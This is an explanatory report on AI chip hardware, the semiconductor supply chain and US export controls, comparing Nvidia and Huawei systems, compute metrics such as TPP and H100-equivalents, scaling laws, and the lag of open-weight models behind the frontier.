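# AI Hardware Policy and the Semiconductor Supply Chain: What Chip-Based Rules Assume and How the Industry Works

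## What is an AI chip, who makes it, and why do governments count chips?

AI hardware policy is the attempt to influence who can build and run artificial intelligence by regulating the chips that AI models run on. The United States has tried it at the largest scale. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and has rewritten those restrictions several times. Officials who write such rules treat computing power, or "compute", as something they can count, ration and withhold, a bit like uranium. How far they can do so depends on what a chip consists of and how many companies handle it between design and final use.

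### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply and add large grids of numbers, called matrices, which is most of the work an AI model does. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the usual reference point, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese line. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains in its analysis of Huawei that people use "chip" for both a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, and the finished package, which holds many dies. Sales figures mostly count finished packages.

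The logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run, and how densely the factory can print transistors, the microscopic switches that make up digital circuits. Chipmakers label each generation of printing technology with a length in nanometers (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm). A smaller number means denser circuits, although the label no longer matches any dimension on the chip.

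The arithmetic units need a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in a laptop. The stack sits right beside the logic die, and thousands of very fine wires connect the two. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires packed that tightly, so the logic dies and memory stacks share an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper routing. The industry calls this joining step advanced packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sells a version called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

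Packaging also lets designers build chips larger than a single die. A logic die can cover only about 850 square millimeters, the area of a large postage stamp, so designers who want more computing power per chip put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

Three specifications describe much of what such a package can do. The first is peak arithmetic speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An H100 reaches roughly two quadrillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. (FLOP without the "/s" is a total count of operations, such as all those used to build one model.) The second is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second, which is 8 terabytes for Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell model. The third is interconnect, the links that carry data between chips working on the same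 job. Memory bandwidth and interconnect matter because a logic die cannot compute while it waits for data, and the largest jobs are spread over tens of thousands of chips.

Training builds a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but users ask for so many that inference uses more compute overall. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites two figures from before ChatGPT's release. Amazon estimated that inference made up 90% of its cloud workload, and Google's figures put inference at 60% of its machine-learning energy use.

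### One chip, from design software to rented hours

A Blackwell chip starts as code in which Nvidia's engineers describe what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that code into a layout of many billions of transistors, then checks the layout against the manufacturer's rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nm. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 85%. The work takes one to two years, most of it spent on verification, because a mistake that forces a redesign costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by six months to a year. Manufacturers also dictate which checking tools their customers use, so designers have little room to switch tools.

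Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, supplying over 60% of all AI compute in Epoch AI's January 2026 data. Google's and Amazon's chips supply most of the rest. Such totals are measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates them by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e. Google's shipments are growing quickly. Its partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e, which was double the compute of the previous quarter according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nvidia is still well ahead. Epoch AI expects it to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026, or close to 6 million a quarter.

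Nvidia and Google design chips but send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Foundries need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues point out that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. SMIC, China's leading foundry, reaches densities of the 5–7 nm class with older deep-ultraviolet machines, but pushing those machines further means patterning a layer in several passes, which slows production and raises costs.

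TSMC is the most important foundry. It fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell on one production line and the chips of Nvidia's competitors Google and AMD on others. It prints many copies of a die onto a silicon disc, or wafer, and cuts them apart. Epoch AI estimates that the dies are made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

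The HBM comes from elsewhere, nearly all of it from three firms. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, reports their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, as calculated by the market researcher Counterpoint: SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding.) The ranking could still change, since SK hynix had 64% a year earlier and Samsung had 21% only one quarter earlier. A fourth maker, China's CXMT, raised its share of ordinary DRAM from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. It has also begun to make HBM, in small volumes so far.

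About eight weeks before shipment, the logic dies and memory stacks arrive at the packager. This is usually TSMC again, because nearly every major AI chip uses its CoWoS packaging. The same company, with most of its advanced plants in Taiwan, therefore both makes the logic dies and assembles them with the memory.

The finished chips then go into servers. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, and a newer Nvidia rack links 72 chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro and other firms build and sell such systems. Assembly doesn't require equipment as rare as an EUV machine, and more companies compete for this work than for any earlier step.

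Epoch AI finds that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers. A separate Epoch AI breakdown shows that Google held the most of any company because of its own TPUs.

However, the companies that use AI chips do not always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A researcher at Epoch AI guesses that those two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide, so the best-known AI developers account for perhaps a quarter of the total. Some capacity is rented more than once. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own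 customers, and that Meta, one of the largest owners, also rents from Google. When capacity is re-rented, the final customer may not know which building the chips are in.

### The case for governing AI through chips

Sastry and colleagues made the fullest argument for using this supply chain as a policy tool. The nineteen authors, who came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities, disagreed about which policies they would want. They agreed that compute is the easiest input to an AI system for a government to control, and that it matters enough to justify the effort.

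Their evidence that compute matters is historical. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing some 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar had doubled only every two years or a little longer, so developers must have got most of the increase by buying more chips. They kept buying because more compute produced better models. Researchers who study "scaling laws" had found that a model's score on its training task improves smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size grow together.

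The case that governments can control compute rests on four properties.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable because they need so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a large data center can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need building permits and an allocation of power. One estimate counted only about 140 data centers worldwide above 100 megawatts in 2023. However, an owner could hide a facility underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data center also does not reveal what runs inside it, and most large ones did not house AI clusters at the time.

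It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can keep others from using it. The owner of a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip occupied by one customer's job can't run another's at the same time. Data and algorithms are different because anyone can copy them for free once they are published online. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

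Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each chip model has a published arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed. Nobody has a good unit for measuring talent, another ingredient of AI progress.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain, with one maker of EUV machines, one dominant foundry and one dominant designer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with that of nuclear technology. The sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield was also a lead author on the other 2024 paper, so the comparison extends that paper's argument and does not independently confirm it.

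Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that a government could do three things. It could see more of what AI developers are doing, for example by requiring cloud companies to report very large training jobs. It could change who gets compute, by subsidizing it or denying it. And it could enforce other rules, since a developer who breaks them can lose access to chips. They also explain why a government might want to act before anyone has used a model for harm. A finished model runs on far less hardware than its training needed, and thieves can copy it, so once it is in circulation, the government has mostly lost the chance to control it through large data centers.

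The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Some dangerous systems, such as those in biology, may need little compute. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips, find workarounds and build their own industry.

### US rules, October 2022 to November 2026

When the argument was published, the United States had already been acting on a version of it for over a year. BIS's export rules rate a chip mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 instead set a threshold for training runs and asked developers to report those above it. The controls have expanded irregularly, or "in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster's client alert on the newest rule, *BIS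 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), puts it.

| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | First AI chip controls | BIS restricted sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI, and of advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 17, 2023 | Revised chip controls | BIS redrew the limits that decide which chips need a license |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
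| December 2, 2024 | Memory controls | BIS extended the controls to HBM sold separately from a chip |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | BIS set out a tiered licensing system for AI chips covering the whole world |
| January 2025 | Foundry Due Diligence Rule | BIS told foundries and packagers to presume that advanced logic chips fall under the controls unless they can show otherwise |
| May 2025 | Non-enforcement announcement | BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
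| January 2026 | Revised license policy for China | BIS began to consider applications for chips of the Nvidia H200 class case by case |
| November 19, 2026 | Remote-access rule | BIS required licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, and rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

### What chip-based rules take for granted

A government that regulates AI by counting chips relies on at least six assumptions. They are separate, and a rule can still work if one is false but fail if another is.

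- *A count of chips measures compute.* Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak 4-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, and each is one chip. Converting to H100-equivalents corrects for arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, interconnect and software, and Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy.

- *Compute measures capability.* Even Sastry and colleagues describe training compute as "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do.

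- *Specifications separate dangerous chips from harmless ones.* The 2022 rule made exceptions for consumer hardware such as gaming chips, which were already becoming powerful enough to raise doubts about the exception.

- *The logic die is the scarce part.* Speed limits and controls on foundries both aim at logic. In 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

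- *The seller knows the user.* A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, to a data center owner, to a second cloud company and only then to whoever runs a model on it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 nonetheless turns on what the exporter knows when the chip changes hands.

- *Few suppliers means easy control.* ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Washington reaches them partly through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with American technology, and partly through the cooperation of their governments. Nor does any of these companies have a ready replacement, so a government that leans on one of them puts its own supply of chips at risk along with its rival's.

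## What does a chip count or a total of computing power leave out?

Counting chips works only if the chips are alike. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jensen Huang* that China makes 60%, perhaps more, of the world's "mainstream" chips. Most of these chips control car engines, washing machines and industrial motors, and are useless for training a language model. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a reply to Huang in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that one Nvidia B200 does as much arithmetic as about 20,000 automotive microcontrollers. (The ratio is probably closer to 10,000, because ChinaTalk uses a speed that the B200 reaches only when it can skip half of the numbers.) Chips built for AI differ less, but Nvidia's B300 still does about 15 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within US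 limits on chip speed.

### From chips to operations

Counting operations per second accounts for that difference, but an operation isn't a fixed quantity either. Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet also lists 3,958 trillion, a speed the chip reaches only if software has first set half of the numbers to zero.

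US officials have struggled for decades to measure computing power. Until 2006 they rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), government departments concluded that the formula had not kept up with computer design and rated cheap, widely available processors as highly as specialized supercomputers. The replacement counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it shows very little about an AI chip that works with 8-bit numbers. For the first AI chip rule, in 2022, BIS multiplied operations per second by bit length but did not define an "operation", and exporters complained that the industry had no agreed definition. BIS agreed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and switched to total processing performance (TPP), which still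 multiplies by bit length but specifies what to count.

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, and operations skipped because a value is zero do not count. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result applies. The H100's 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives about 15,830. Its 16-bit speed gives the same result, because the speed is half as high and the bit length is twice as long. The H20 comes to 296 × 8 = 2,368, or 15% of the H100's result.

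TPP is calculated for each chip, but officials can also add it up across chips. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, as it stood in February 2025, an exporter could send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year. That is about 1,700 H100s or 1,700 H200s, although each H200 holds 76% more data in memory than an H100 and reads it 43% faster.

H100-equivalents (H100e) have the same limitation because they are also based on peak arithmetic speed. For chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which cannot process 8-bit floating-point numbers, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

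| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed, one way (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 54,000 | 2.3 | 288 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 12,032 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
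| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The B300's TPP is calculated from its 4-bit speed of 13,500 trillion operations per second. The version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks is about a tenth faster than the one listed. The 910C's 8-bit speed is for operations on whole numbers. Huawei also lists a 950DT with 96 GB of memory.

Reading across the table, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic but more memory, faster memory and equally fast links.

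### One model on an H20 and an H100

Suppose a company runs a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and stores each in one byte, so the model takes up 70 GB. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all 70 GB from memory for every token. With a single user, this reading takes up nearly all the time. The H20 reads 4.0 TB a second, so it can produce about 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3.35 TB a second and can produce about 48. A buyer who wanted the fastest answers for one user would therefore choose the H20, even though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP.

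Companies rarely serve one person at a time. Once the chip has read a parameter, it can use it for many users' tokens, so extra users cost almost no extra reading. They do cost arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, and at some number of users the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. With one byte per parameter, that happens when

number of users = peak speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

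An H20's total output stops growing at about 37 simultaneous users, and an H100's at about 295. Adding users beyond that point makes each one wait longer.

| Simultaneous users | H20, tokens per second in total | H100, tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The order reverses at about 44 users, and by 295 the H100 produces nearly seven times as much.

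Real systems show the same trade-off between speed for each user and total output. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper from Huawei and SiliconFlow, ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on Ascend 910C chips. When they allowed 50 milliseconds per token, each chip handled 96 requests at once and produced 1,943 tokens a second. Lowering the limit to 15 milliseconds forced them to cut the requests to 8, and output fell to 538 tokens a second.

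The biggest omission from the H20 example is probably the stored record of each conversation, which engineers call the KV cache. The chip rereads this record for every new token, and users cannot share it. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the record of a 4,000-token conversation takes up about 0.65 GB at 8 bits. After loading the model, an H100 has 10 GB to spare, enough for about 15 such conversations, so it could not serve 295 at once. Operators get around this by spreading the model over several chips, but then the links between chips matter too. Even with enough memory, the time spent reading all those records cuts the H100's advantage at high numbers of users from nearly sevenfold to roughly twofold.

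Model design can also change the result. Zuo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek found a way to shrink these records by up to 93%, which makes arithmetic more important relative to memory. A regulator could therefore choose a balance of specifications that suits this year's models but not next year's.

The example also leaves out prefill, the stage in which a chip processes the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so prefill depends mostly on arithmetic speed, as training often does. Huawei makes one version of its new chip for prefill, the Ascend 950PR, and another for producing tokens, the 950DT. According to Epoch AI, the two use the same logic dies and so have the same TPP, but the 950PR has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the 950DT has 4 TB/s.

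BIS has since added memory bandwidth to its rules. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip for China qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 TB/s. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data center company Introl, notes that AMD's MI325X is only just under both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and 6 TB/s. Applicants must also report the chip's link speed, memory capacity and peak power consumption, but the rule doesn't limit these.

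### Precision, links and software

A total needs to be corrected for precision, the length in bits of the numbers a chip processes, as well as for memory. A B300 replaces 2.3 H100s on 8-bit work, or 3.4 by TPP. On work that tolerates 4-bit numbers it replaces 6.8, because the H100 processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk reports that developers have begun to train new models with 4-bit numbers, and that running a finished model rarely needs more than 4 bits. If so, today's totals in H100e understate the newest Nvidia chips by as much as a factor of three.

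In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire makes a similar complaint about TPP and points out that Huawei's best chips of 2025 had no native support for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. The lack of 8-bit support may matter less than it seems, because Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit whole numbers, which the 910C does support, and measured accuracy comparable to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. They had no similar workaround for 4-bit work.

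Links between chips are harder to summarize in one number because their speed depends on distance. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, all the chips can each send 0.9 TB a second to the others at the same time. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 0.1 TB a second per chip. Even the fast links are slower than memory. By ChinaTalk's figures, eight B200s together read 64 TB a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 TB a second with one another.

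Specification sheets can mislead about how fast chips exchange data. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the last quarter of 2026, joins 8,192 chips at 1 TB/s each, which looks faster than Nvidia's current rack. Epoch AI explains that this is the speed at which a chip can push data into a shared network. Data for a distant chip passes through several layers of switches, any of which may be congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much gets through.

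Software also affects how much of a chip's speed is usable. Epoch AI cites a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a rack of B300s produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one popular program for running models and 9,228 with another. The hardware and the speed for each user were the same. Export rules and compute totals would not reflect this nearly fivefold difference.

Huawei's CANN software is more than a decade younger than Nvidia's CUDA. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often call CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

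Even good software leaves much of a chip's computing power unused. In tests, the H100 reached 70–75% of its theoretical speed on large matrix multiplications, which are close to an ideal task. Producing tokens uses far less of a chip's computing power. DeepSeek-R1 activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations. The 1,943 tokens a second that Zuo and colleagues measured on the 910C therefore require about 144 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the chip's peak. Even if consulting the stored conversation doubled that figure, four-fifths of the chip's computing power would be unused.

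All this makes it hard to say what fraction of an H100's performance a 910C provides. The fraction is 76% by TPP, but Blablová and Rahman cite a test by DeepSeek that put it at about 60%. They take this to mean that the 910C reached 80% of its theoretical speed, which assumes that DeepSeek compared it with the H100's theoretical peak. If DeepSeek compared it with what an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C reached less than 60% of its theoretical speed.

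Huawei's results are much better. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report that the 910C produced tokens at 89% of the best published H100 rate they found. They compared their own measurements with other people's published ones, and the systems had different settings. They also emphasize that the 910C produced 17% more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed, but it has about 26% more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the H100, so the hardware alone could account for that lead. The strongest defensible claim is probably that the 910C delivers 60% to 90% of the H100's performance, depending on the task and who is testing.

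### Two countries with the same total

ChinaTalk illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including about 300,000 from the newest generations, housed in a few data centers with fast links, and another 600,000 H100s and similar chips. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips. Only 50,000 are from the newest generations, spread over several sites. Another 450,000 are mid-range, and the remaining 6.5 million are older or weaker, such as the H20. ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train and run the next generation of leading models but Huaweiopolis cannot, no matter how many more chips it adds.

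ChinaTalk gives three reasons: precision, memory bandwidth and links. The first is sound, since H100e totals leave out Nvidiana's capacity for 4-bit work. The memory argument, that much of Huaweiopolis's arithmetic capacity would sit idle waiting for memory, doesn't hold up because weaker chips tend to have more memory bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. One H100e of computing power comes with about 3.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth in B300s, 4.2 TB/s in 910Cs and nearly 27 TB/s in H20s. A country that had reached 2 million H100e mostly with H20s would have far more total memory bandwidth than Nvidiana. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its projections for 2028, where Huawei's output is about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and 3.2% in memory bandwidth.

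So most of ChinaTalk's case depends on the links between chips. During training, chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the model, and a job spread over several times as many chips has more exchanges to coordinate and more parts that can fail. ChinaTalk adds that late updates can stop a model from learning at all, but in most large training runs every chip waits for the slowest one, so poor links mainly waste time. Huaweiopolis could probably train a large model, but it would need much more time and electricity, and Nvidiana might have started on the next model by then.

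The choice of unit has already affected proposed laws. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. His later bill, the SCALE Act, drops that cap and would instead allow exports of chips up to 110% as powerful as the best China can mass-produce. ChinaTalk prefers this approach because it focuses on the strongest chips.

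### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

Huang thinks China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In his interview with Patel, he called AI "a parallel computing problem" and asked why China couldn't put four or ten times as many chips together when it has so much energy. He said China has empty data centers with power already connected, and that its 7 nm chips are "essentially Hopper", the generation of the H100, on which developers trained most of today's models. When Patel objected that Chinese chips have much slower memory, Huang answered that Huawei is a networking company and can connect its chips together.

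Some of this is accurate. The last AI chip that Nvidia made at 7 nm was the A100, a generation before Hopper, but the 910C comes within a quarter of the H100's peak speed by joining two large dies. "Four or ten times" is also about the right ratio, since matching a B300 takes three 910Cs on 8-bit work and nine on 4-bit work. Huang has an obvious interest in the answer, because Nvidia wants permission to sell in China. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang tries to have it both ways by claiming that Nvidia's chips are far better, yet that China already has all the chipmaking capacity it needs.

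The best evidence for Huang's view is a machine that Huawei already sells. CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks through switches in another four. The links between racks are optical, and any chip can reach any other at nearly the same speed. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data leaves the eight-chip node it started in. Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, judged Huawei to be a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack:

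| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations/s) | 300 | 180 |
| High-bandwidth memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 |

In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao argues that ChinaTalk compares chips when it should compare systems. He describes ChinaTalk's example, Huaweiopolis, as a country of weak chips on ordinary networks. Huawei, he says, is instead trying to make thousands of chips work as one machine, with shared memory and a single set of communication rules, so that less time is wasted between them. He has a point, since nothing in ChinaTalk's example resembles Huawei's CloudMatrix. Liao also argues that Chinese customers are not choosing between Huawei and Nvidia on equal terms. A less efficient system that they can reliably buy may be worth more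 to them than a better one that Washington can withhold.

The design suits some models particularly well. Most of DeepSeek-R1 is divided into 256 "experts", only eight of which process any given token. Zuo and colleagues spread these experts, with some duplicates, over 160 chips so that each die held one. This gives the model a lot of combined memory bandwidth, and the messages between chips stay small. Work that needs large, constant transfers between distant chips would benefit less, particularly on the 8,192-chip successor.

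CloudMatrix's lead in arithmetic also depends on the precision of the numbers. On 16-bit numbers, it is about two-thirds faster than the Nvidia rack. But on 4-bit numbers, a rack of 72 B300s reaches about 1,080 quadrillion operations a second. CloudMatrix has no 4-bit mode, so it would do the same work at its 8-bit speed of about 580 quadrillion.

Large linked systems are also difficult to build and keep running. CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. In 2022 Nvidia announced a 256-chip system that also used optical links, then dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. The published results for CloudMatrix are for inference. Blablová and Rahman noted in July 2025 that Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only a few thousand chips, while the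 largest runs elsewhere used far more. Liao concedes that Huawei still has to show that its larger systems can train leading models reliably and keep most of their chips in use.

Huang's claim about energy is better supported. CloudMatrix uses about four times as much power as the Nvidia rack, and about 2.5 times as much for the same amount of computation. Patel and colleagues don't expect this to hold China back, because the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid. But they say China is short of silicon. Although cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run, a buyer still has to obtain five times as many of them.

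McGuire argues that Huawei cannot make many of these large systems. On assumptions he considers generous to Huawei, it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks. Comparing those counts exaggerates the gap, because Huawei's systems hold 384 or 8,192 chips and Nvidia's racks hold 72. The comparison also assumes that every Nvidia chip goes into such a rack. In total computing power, Huawei would still produce about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 and 2% in 2027 under the same assumptions.

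## Does more computing power mean more capable AI?

Even a perfect count of every country's AI chips, corrected for memory, the links between chips and software, would measure only an input to AI. Inferring capability from that count requires assumptions, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that more compute helps a developer build better models. A stronger one is that a country's total compute predicts how good its best model will be. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also set legal thresholds at fixed numbers of training operations, as if a given amount of compute marked a given level of danger.

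### What one developer gains

The evidence that compute helps an individual developer is strong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

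N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. With the best split, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69, and the next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. The gains are dependable, but each one takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Nobody has an equally good formula for using loss to predict the abilities governments care about, such as breaking into a computer.

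Developers also need compute for much more than the final training run. Most of AI labs' compute spending goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, estimates that a lab with 3.5 times a rival's compute might do research 1.9 times as fast. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so doubling a lab's compute would make its research about 1.4 times as fast.

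A developer can also waste its compute. Epoch AI points out that the best American and Chinese models have not always used the most training compute, and says xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

### A large lead in compute and a small lead in models

If national totals of computing power predicted AI capability, China would be far behind the United States. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. Parrack puts it at nine times. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, also a ratio of about seven to one. All such figures rest partly on indirect evidence.

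Researchers usually measure the gap between models in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses leading models' scores on an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model (available only through its developer) first matched the score of the best open-weight model (whose parameters anyone can download). On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

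The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on November 4, and it has grown by one day every day since.

Other researchers find longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

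| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
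| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
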